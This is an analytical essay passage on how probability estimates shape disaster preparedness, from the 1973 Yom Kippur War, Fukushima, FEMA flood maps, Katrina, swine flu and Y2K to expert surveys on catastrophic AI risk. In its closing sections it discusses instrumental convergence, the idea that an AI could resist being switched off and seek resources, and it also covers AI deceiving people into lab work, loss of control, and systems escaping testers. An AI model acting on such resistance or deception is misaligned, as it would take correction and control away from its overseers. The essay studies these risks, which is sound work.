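A rule that triggers preparations at a given warning sign will cause many false alarms if the disaster is rare. Suppose officials put the probability of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and act on a sign that is 20 times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't. They should expect about 50 false alarms for every real one. A rule to call up some Israeli reservists whenever Egypt massed its troops would probably have worked in October 1973, but it would also have applied to the exercises of 1971, 1972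 and May 1973. Officials who adopt such a rule need a response they can repeat many times, and should tell the public beforehand that most alarms will be false. Otherwise, the false alarms may lead them to abandon the rule before a real disaster.

### Protecting people who disagree

In all three cases, someone inside the organisation had noticed the danger. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an Israeli intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning in 1973 that Syria would attack. If other analysts learn from such reprimands that a warning could damage their careers, they will report only the dangers they are nearly sure of, and their superiors will mistake their silence about the rest for evidence of safety.

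After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate office to argue against its own conclusions. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers staffed it, and their papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision makers. Analysts could also send a dissenting opinion to the top without their superiors' approval.

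These reforms did not prevent the surprise in 2023. Israeli media have reported that the head of the devil's advocate unit warned in the weeks before 7 October that Hamas might start a conflict, and that senior officers did not change their assessment. The IDF's investigators nevertheless listed a lack of critical internal review among the failures, according to the Center for Israel Education. The unit may have given a useful warning, but nobody had to respond to it.

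A devil's advocate is assigned to object whether or not the danger is real, so the objection alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of danger. Officials learn something only if they examine the reasons, which they may be too busy to do. An analyst who risks a reprimand to disagree gives stronger evidence just by speaking up.

Experiments partly support this. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that groups generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. Israel's record is only one failure, and any successes would be hard to identify because they would look like ordinary accurate assessments. Still, it suggests that dissenters need both protection and a guaranteed response, such as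 a written answer from a senior officer who must say what evidence would change the assessment.

### Independent review

The Agranat Commission objected that only one body had assessed intelligence for the whole government in 1973. Ministers had no second opinion to compare with Zeira's. Israel later strengthened assessment in other bodies, and by 2023 both military intelligence and the Shin Bet were watching Hamas, but neither foresaw its attack. Two agencies that share information, contacts and assumptions can make the same mistake, and their agreement can make a mistaken estimate look well supported.

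TEPCO also asked the civil engineers for a review. Many members of their tsunami committee came from the electricity industry, and no deadline forced the company to act if the work was slow. A review can settle a real doubt, but it also lets managers postpone an expensive decision without rejecting the warning.

The owner of another Japanese nuclear plant, Tokai No. 2, acted on an outside estimate. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a new tsunami forecast for its coast. The company responded by building a higher wall, 6.1 metres instead of 4.9, around the pumps that cooled the plant's emergency generators. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through an unfinished section and disabled one of the three generators, but the other two kept running and the reactor stayed cool.

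## How far low estimates are to blame for poor preparation

People may fail to prepare for a disaster because experts told them it was very unlikely, or they might have done nothing even if the estimate had been higher. The owners of Tokai No. 2 and Fukushima Daiichi both received a new, higher estimate of the tsunami that could reach their plants, but only Tokai's owner built a higher wall in time, so something besides the estimate must have made the difference.

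### What a study of disasters leaves out

Most of the evidence against low estimates comes from inquiries into disasters, which start after something has gone wrong and look for people who had said it wouldn't. The table sorts cases by what experts said and what happened.

| | Disaster happened | Disaster did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | Challenger, Israel in October 1973 | Strangelets at colliders, and many cases nobody recorded |
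| Experts took it seriously | New Orleans in 2005 | Swine flu in 1976, the year 2000 problem |

Books and inquiries concentrate on cases where experts dismissed a risk and disaster followed. Hardly anyone investigates a dismissal that proved right, such as physicists' assurance that a collider would not destroy the Earth. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often dismissals are wrong. If experts correctly give each of 10,000 hazards a 1 in 1,000 chance, about ten will happen. A historian who studies only those ten will find that experts dismissed the risk every time, even though all their estimates were right.

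To tell whether low estimates cause poor preparation, we also need cases in which experts took the danger seriously. If people prepare just as badly after a serious warning as after a dismissal, the dismissal isn't what stops them. Studying only disasters is misleading, because good preparation can prevent a disaster and so keep the case out of the sample. Suppose people prepare for 30% of hazards whatever the experts say, and preparation prevents nine in ten of the disasters that would otherwise happen. Then 96% of the disasters that do happen will strike people who hadn't prepared. An investigator who looked only at disasters that experts had dismissed as unlikely would see that 96% and blame the experts, although their estimates had no effect on preparation in this example.

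Hindsight adds to the problem. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and say how likely various outcomes had been. People who knew the real outcome gave it a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Members of an inquiry know that the catastrophe happened, so they will tend to find the original estimate more foolish than it was.

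Reluctance to prepare can also lead to a low estimate, because managers who don't want to pay for a precaution have a reason to prefer the expert who says it is unnecessary. Case studies can rarely rule this out. A better test would change the official estimate for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to their willingness to prepare.

### Homes moved into and out of flood zones

American flood maps come fairly close to that test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws a high-risk zone wherever it puts the chance of a flood above 1% a year. When it redraws a map, it adds some homes to the zone and removes others, so their owners get a new official estimate even though the homes are the same.

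Anecdotes about homes outside the zone are common. PreventionWeb carried one from around Mexico Beach, Florida, where some owners did not have to buy flood insurance and, according to local residents, many had not bought it. But most Americans don't buy flood insurance wherever they live, so the anecdote doesn't show that the map was the reason these owners went without it.

Weill (2023), in *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information*, combined the digital maps that FEMA released between 2005 and 2019 with records of 60 million insurance policies. Because public funding was limited, some neighbourhoods got their new map years before others. Weill compared neighbourhoods that had just received one with neighbourhoods still waiting for a map that would make a similar change. Insurance had followed the same trend in both groups before the maps arrived, which makes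 it more likely that the maps caused the later differences.

The number of insurance policies fell by about 10% within two years where a new map moved homes out of the high-risk zone, and rose by almost 40% where it moved homes in. In both cases, about one household dropped or bought a policy for every five properties that changed zone. Weill found no clear effect where the new map was easier to look up but didn't change the zones.

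This is good evidence that lowering an official estimate reduces preparation, but part of the effect comes from a legal rule. Homeowners in the high-risk zone who have a federally backed mortgage are required to buy flood insurance, though the rule may not always be followed. Weill could not fully separate the effect of this rule from that of changed beliefs, and found signs of both. The response was slightly stronger where more homes had mortgages, as we would expect if the rule mattered. But when a new map added homes to the zone, their neighbours just outside it also bought more insurance, although the rule didn't apply to them. Lenders react to the maps too. Sastry (2022), in *Who Bears Flood Risk?*, found that lenders in Florida use flood insurance to pass the risk to the government, and ask under-insured households for larger down payments.

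FEMA removed 2.4 million homes from the zone, and lobbying by people unwilling to prepare probably doesn't explain most of the removals. Homeowners and city officials do have reasons to lobby, since being inside the zone raises premiums and lowers house prices. But Weill compared the maps with an independent flood model from the First Street Foundation, a research group, and the model also placed about 1.7 million of those homes outside the zone. Many of the owners who dropped their insurance were therefore responding to a correct estimate. The larger error was omitting about 5.2 million homes that belonged in the zone according to the model. They were outside it on both the old maps and the new ones, mostly because FEMA's maps leave out flooding caused directly by rain.

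If FEMA moved those 5.2 million homes into the zone and their owners responded like the households in Weill's study, about a million more would buy insurance and roughly four million would not. The national figures fit this. A Congressional Budget Office report cited in *InsurAgent* (2025) found that the federal programme insured 18% of properties in high-risk zones and 4% of properties elsewhere. Even if the zone accounted for the whole difference, more than 80% of owners whose official risk estimate is high have no federal flood policy.

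Price is probably one reason. The average policy cost about $1,000 a year inside the zone and $420 outside it, so an owner who learns of a higher risk also gets a higher bill. In Mulder's (2021) model, moving a home into the zone can therefore raise or lower the chance that its owner buys insurance, although it encourages owners to make the home safer. Income also matters. Rickard (2024), in *Inequalities in Insuring Climate Risks*, found that all kinds of households bought more insurance when flood risk became more noticeable, but richer ones were much more likely to raise their houses above flood level.

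### New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that trap any water that gets over them. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded the city and killed more than 1,500 people in all, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Experts had recognized the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* reported that in 2001 FEMA had ranked a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans among the three most likely disasters.

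The committee's chapter *Hurricane Pam* describes what officials did with this knowledge. In 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city and turned away at the last moment. Emergency planners took this as a warning, unlike many participants in the near-miss experiments. They began work on a plan in 1999 and asked FEMA for money in August 2000, but got no answer. A contractor started gathering information in 2001, but budget problems, staff moving to homeland security, and disagreements between the state and FEMA repeatedly interrupted the work.

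The planners finally got money for a full exercise in 2004, on condition that they spent it by the end of September. More than 300 people met that July to work through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam that killed 67,000 people. To save money, the organisers had already cut the part about evacuating people before the storm, reasoning that other plans covered it. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

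Saving that $15,000 would be hard to justify even if the storm was very unlikely. Suppose the session would have saved one in every thousand of those 67,000 people, and the storm had a 1% chance of coming while the plan was still useful. The session would then have cost about $22,000 per expected life saved. If the storm's chance was only 1 in 1,000, the cost would rise to about $224,000, still far below the several million dollars that American agencies were willing to spend to save a life. The share of people saved and the storm's chances are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

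When planners met again in July 2005, they agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and those present judged transport planning less than 10% complete. No level of government followed through on arranging the buses. In *Hurricane Katrina*, the senators also criticised Louisiana for not thinking more about how to fill the gaps in federal funding.

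The senators wrote with hindsight, and they acknowledge that the unfinished plan improved the response. Still, the documents from before the storm show that officials expected roughly what happened. Officials can also estimate a high probability without feeling much urgency. FEMA's former head of response said that money became easier to get only after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, when the agency's director came back from the region "obsessed with catastrophic events."

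### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus, related to one found in pigs, spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. The government set out to vaccinate the entire population, but no pandemic came. The next health secretary asked for a study of the decision, which Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed from documents and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

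An advisory committee met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg report in the chapter *Sencer Decides* that most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, though one, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely. Nobody asked for or offered a figure. The members agreed only that a pandemic was possible, and one summed up, "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice."

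*Cooper Endorses*, the following chapter, describes what happened to those private odds. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean it was above zero. He considered that enough, because no politician could later tell voters that the government had done nothing about a danger of 2% or 5%. He then wrote to the budget director that there "will be a major flu epidemic" and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Within five days, officials in Washington had turned "unlikely" into "will", whereas an official at L'Aquila had turned it into "no danger".

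The missing numbers mattered because another disaster like 1918 required the virus both to spread and to be as deadly as the 1918 strain. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some members had applied their figure to each condition separately. If both chances were 2%, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was 1 in 25. Suppose such a pandemic would have killed a million people and Sencer's programme would have saved half of them. At its expected cost of $134 million, the programme would have cost about $670,000 per expected life saved at the lower odds and $6,700 at the higher ones. This calculation leaves out milder pandemics, which would strengthen the case for vaccination, and side effects, which would weaken it. But a hundredfold range was surely worth discussing before anyone committed to vaccinating 200 million people.

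The private figures may be too low, because the members recalled them after the pandemic had failed to appear. Hindsight makes both false alarms and mistaken dismissals look more foolish. According to the chapter *Reflections*, some scientists resented having to give estimates for an academic paper. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud that they had refused to give Mathews a number.

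Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. On 16 December the government suspended it to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

The government could have taken the danger seriously without deciding in March to vaccinate people, although manufacturers had to order eggs within two weeks to make the vaccine in time. At the committee's meeting, Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because immunity takes two weeks to develop and they thought air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg write that they would have preferred to wait for an agreed trigger, such as a second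 outbreak of a certain size. Critics in the states told them that the states could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of such a trigger, which might have been too slow if Sencer's staff were right about air travel.

### The year 2000 problem and the preparedness paradox

Programmers had long stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail on 1 January 2000. By some estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent $300 billion or more on repairs. The day passed with few serious failures, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

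This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes the danger look as if it had never been real. Bayes' rule shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone thought the fault was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that repairs would prevent 90% of serious trouble. A quiet New Year should lower their probability that the fault had been serious only from 50% to 47%, because a quiet New Year was likely either way. Without repairs, if a serious fault had a 90% chance of causing visible trouble, a quiet New Year should lower that probability to 9%.

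Places that prepared less are therefore better evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of these countries relied less on old computer systems, and they could use corrected software that others had paid for. Real faults did get through, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover this until May.

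The paradox doesn't explain every false alarm. Swine flu didn't spread in countries without mass vaccination either, so the American programme can't have stopped it.

Preparation that reduces a risk can also discourage other preparation, because experts correctly lower their estimates. After Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers invested heavily in levees, floodgates and pumps around New Orleans, and the city's 2016 map moved many homes out of the high-risk zone. If the owners of those homes responded like others in Weill's study, some dropped their flood insurance and now depend more heavily on the levees.

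### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Sencer's staff worried about "crying wolf", and the same worry gives experts a reason to keep their estimates low. The evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. South Carolina's experience with Hurricanes Bertha and Fran suggested that one false alarm may matter little when the next storm is clearly approaching.

Tornadoes provide more data, because most American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people where recent warnings had more often been false. A false alarm rate one standard deviation higher went with 12–29% more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But people's beliefs about how often warnings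 were false were unrelated to the true rate in their county. People may learn to ignore warnings without keeping count, or counties with more false alarms may differ in some other way.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, using a game in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. Participants followed the advice less when it was often wrong, but modestly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. An official who worries about false alarms may therefore do better to report a 10% chance than to stay silent until the danger is nearly certain.

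The false alarm over swine flu in 1976 may have affected officials more than the public. Neustadt and Fineberg thought its effect on the public was small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. Many of the people who had run or advised the vaccination programme were still visibly upset more than a year later. A false alarm could therefore reduce preparation mainly by making experts reluctant to give the next warning.

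### How much a better estimate would change

One way to measure how far a low estimate is to blame is by how often a correct one would have led people to prepare. A correct estimate would have led about one in five American households to buy flood insurance, including those whose lenders required it. The other four in five had reasons not to buy it that a better flood map didn't remove, such as the price. Nobody has a comparable figure for governments or companies. The household figure is a poor guide to how a ministry would respond to a one-in-a-million estimate, because flood insurance is a private purchase against a fairly common danger.

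Among organisations, the estimate seems to matter most when everything else needed for preparation is already in place. In October 1973 the Israeli army had reservists and a procedure for calling them up. A higher estimate of the chance of war would probably have been enough to get them called up, so the low estimate deserves much of the blame. In New Orleans the estimate was already high, but the preparations lacked money, drivers and an agency obliged to finish the plan. British planners estimated the chance of a pandemic correctly but misjudged what the disease would be like.

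The blame can't be divided neatly among these causes. If a town needs both a high risk estimate and money before it will build a flood wall, and it has neither, fixing only one won't get the wall built. An inquiry could correctly blame either the low estimate or the lack of money. Politics can be a third obstacle, since voters reward relief more than preparedness. Better estimates therefore help most where someone already has the means to act and a rule that ties action to the estimate, as mortgage lenders do with the flood map. Where there is no money or nobody is in charge, officials can know almost exactly what is coming and still be unprepared, for example with buses but no drivers.

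## What experts estimate about catastrophic harm from AI

No AI system has yet killed people on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Engineers also can't calculate the risk from systems that don't exist yet by multiplying the failure rates of their safeguards. Experts rely mainly on judgement, and their estimates range from 1 in 200,000 to near certainty.

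These estimates differ partly because the experts were answering different questions. "Catastrophe" can mean a million deaths or human extinction, and the period can be three years or the whole future. Some estimates assume that governments do nothing, while others account for the precautions the expert expects.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The most careful comparison of experts and forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022 to study threats to humanity's survival. Participants explained their forecasts and could win prizes for good explanations. Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with FRI, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction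 as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people.

| Harm from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups differed proportionally more about extinction by 2030 than by 2100. For 2030, the experts estimated a 1 in 5,000 chance and the superforecasters 1 in a million, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of eight.

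Participants argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Sceptics said that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the great effort of killing them. Others listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that only one attempt would have to succeed.

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can do any work a person can. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' at first, but only a little over twice as high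 when both groups assumed AGI and considered the longer period. Much of their disagreement seems to be about how soon the danger would come. This comparison is rough, because only about 20 experts answered and the later questions defined extinction less precisely.

FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Forecasters also predicted other participants' answers, and those who came closest scored best. The top fifth gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are better, because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts together.

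Other researchers have split the risk into steps, as engineers do in a fault tree. Hadshar cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who considered AI systems capable of planning and seeking power. He gave a 65% chance that building them would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones would then do very serious damage, of perhaps a trillion dollars or more. Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 14%, and he put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 5%. Carlsmith had to estimate each probability by judgment, whereas an engineer can measure how often a pump fails. Lowering each of the four by a fifth reduces the 14% to 5.5%.

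### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The 2,778 participants, about 15% of those contacted, had all recently published at one of six leading venues. Those who reached the questions on extinction answered one of three randomly assigned versions. Each version covered human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which humans survive but lose control of their future.

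| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers gave the outcome in the second row a higher probability than the one in the first. It can't be more likely, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster. The difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The effect is far smaller than the one FRI found when it changed the answer format for the public, but it suggests that these answers are not precise.

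The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the two dates should be much closer.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the latest round. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. On the general question, the median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

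In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, summarised researchers' median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". This overstates their estimate, because the 10% also covers futures in which people survive but lose control.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, and they may differ from the rest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions presupposed a concern with existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions got similar answers. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one phrase, but it doesn't show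 what the people who didn't reply think.

The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. If company researchers are also more worried about extinction, the surveys may understate concern in the field as a whole.

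The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers said in their own words what worried them most. Existential threats were not prominent in the answers. This is compatible with experts' probability estimates, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about a smaller harm that seems certain.

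### Estimates with a lower bar for catastrophe

In late 2025, researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymized reasoning and could revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. Assuming practical precautions, they still put five above 10%, including the concentration of power and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks.

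These figures are far higher than the tournament's, but a catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the tournament required about 800 million deaths. A Japanese court put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 13.3 trillion yen, which is close to $100 billion. IDM, a trade magazine, reports that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. If AI disasters became rarer with size in the same way as nuclear losses, one 800 times larger would be about 100 times rarer, so a 10% chance of a million deaths would correspond to a 0.1% chance of 800 million. That is between the superforecasters' 0.01% and the experts' 0.35% for 2030. Nobody knows how the likelihood of AI disasters changes with their size, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

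The MIT estimates will also be easier to check. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high. Still, if no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.

In a smaller survey, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 about plausibility instead of probability, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not plausible at all. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The survey shows widespread concern, but it does not show how probable the researchers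 think a catastrophe is, because "somewhat plausible" is even harder to turn into a number than "unlikely" and a major risk to humanity is not the same as a catastrophe.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can estimate the risk. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others thought the risk low, and a third group, which a median would leave out, said that too little was known for an estimate.

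### Public statements in September 2026

Most people heard about these estimates from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment, supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

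Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC the same week that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, so it would be a mistake to treat his 10% as a measurement. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that the risk is too large to ignore and that he knows of no good argument for a much lower figure.

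Other public estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time period. It also mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Williams's figure is less certain because it comes from a cryptocurrency news site. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

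These statements can't replace a survey, because someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% has less reason to resign or post about it. Some cynics quoted by the Los Angeles Times suspect the large AI companies of stressing the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. That motive could explain an executive's warning, but it doesn't explain Coxon's well, since he had just left. Hubinger's figure is still surprisingly high compared with the tournament, where AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%. Either opinions have changed a lot since 2022, or the people closest to the newest systems see more danger than other experts do.

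### Why some experts put the risk near zero

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was below 1%. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Other experts also take this danger seriously, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they gave roughly a 25% chance that two more large democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. The danger of centralized control is a further reason to worry, and doesn't show that a takeover by AI is unlikely.

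LeCun gave a more direct reason in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that the urge to dominate evolved in some social animals, and that a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. If so, an AI system could resist its operators without any urge to dominate them. How strongly this would apply to real systems depends on how they are trained and how consistently they pursue goals, and experts disagree about both.

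Other sceptics object to the lack of detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some evidence could prove them wrong. It is fair to demand this of predictions of extinction, but estimates below 1% are just as hard to test. Both sides could predict smaller events, such as how often AI systems will escape their testers' control.

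Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in biology, explains in the same article why a computer system would struggle to make a deadly virus. He says the ingredients, temperatures and order of steps all have to be right, and that if such work were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, replies that a far more capable system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Those people would still face the difficulties Xing describes, though the system might help them with some. Xing's argument also applies much more to extinction than to loss of control, which would not require killing anyone. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still reasonably give a high estimate in answer to AI Impacts' broader question.

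Optimists in the Los Angeles Times article say that most predicted disasters never happen because people fix problems as they appear, citing the year 2000 problem. But people fixed that problem in advance, after experts had warned them, so the example supports taking precautions because it suggests they can work.

### Whether sceptics know less about the arguments

Some people who worry about AI think sceptics have never studied the case for danger. Field (2025) tested this with 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors),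 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, which guaranteed a few participants who were both worried and well informed. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and he acknowledges that those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

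*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found no such link among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't. Afterwards, newcomers raised their estimates the most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The results are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because the attendees had chosen to hear Soares himself speak about extinction and their median estimate was already around 50%.

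Unfamiliarity may explain some of the low estimates, but it can't explain LeCun's or those of the tournament's superforecasters, who spent months reading the other side's arguments. More usefully, Field found that people who see AI as a tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that its users can switch it off and that the risks are overstated, while people who see it as an agent tend to reject all three claims. Reading a short warning about the danger did little to change people's opinions.

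### How well forecasters have predicted AI so far

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three written tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

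| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate every kind of progress. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

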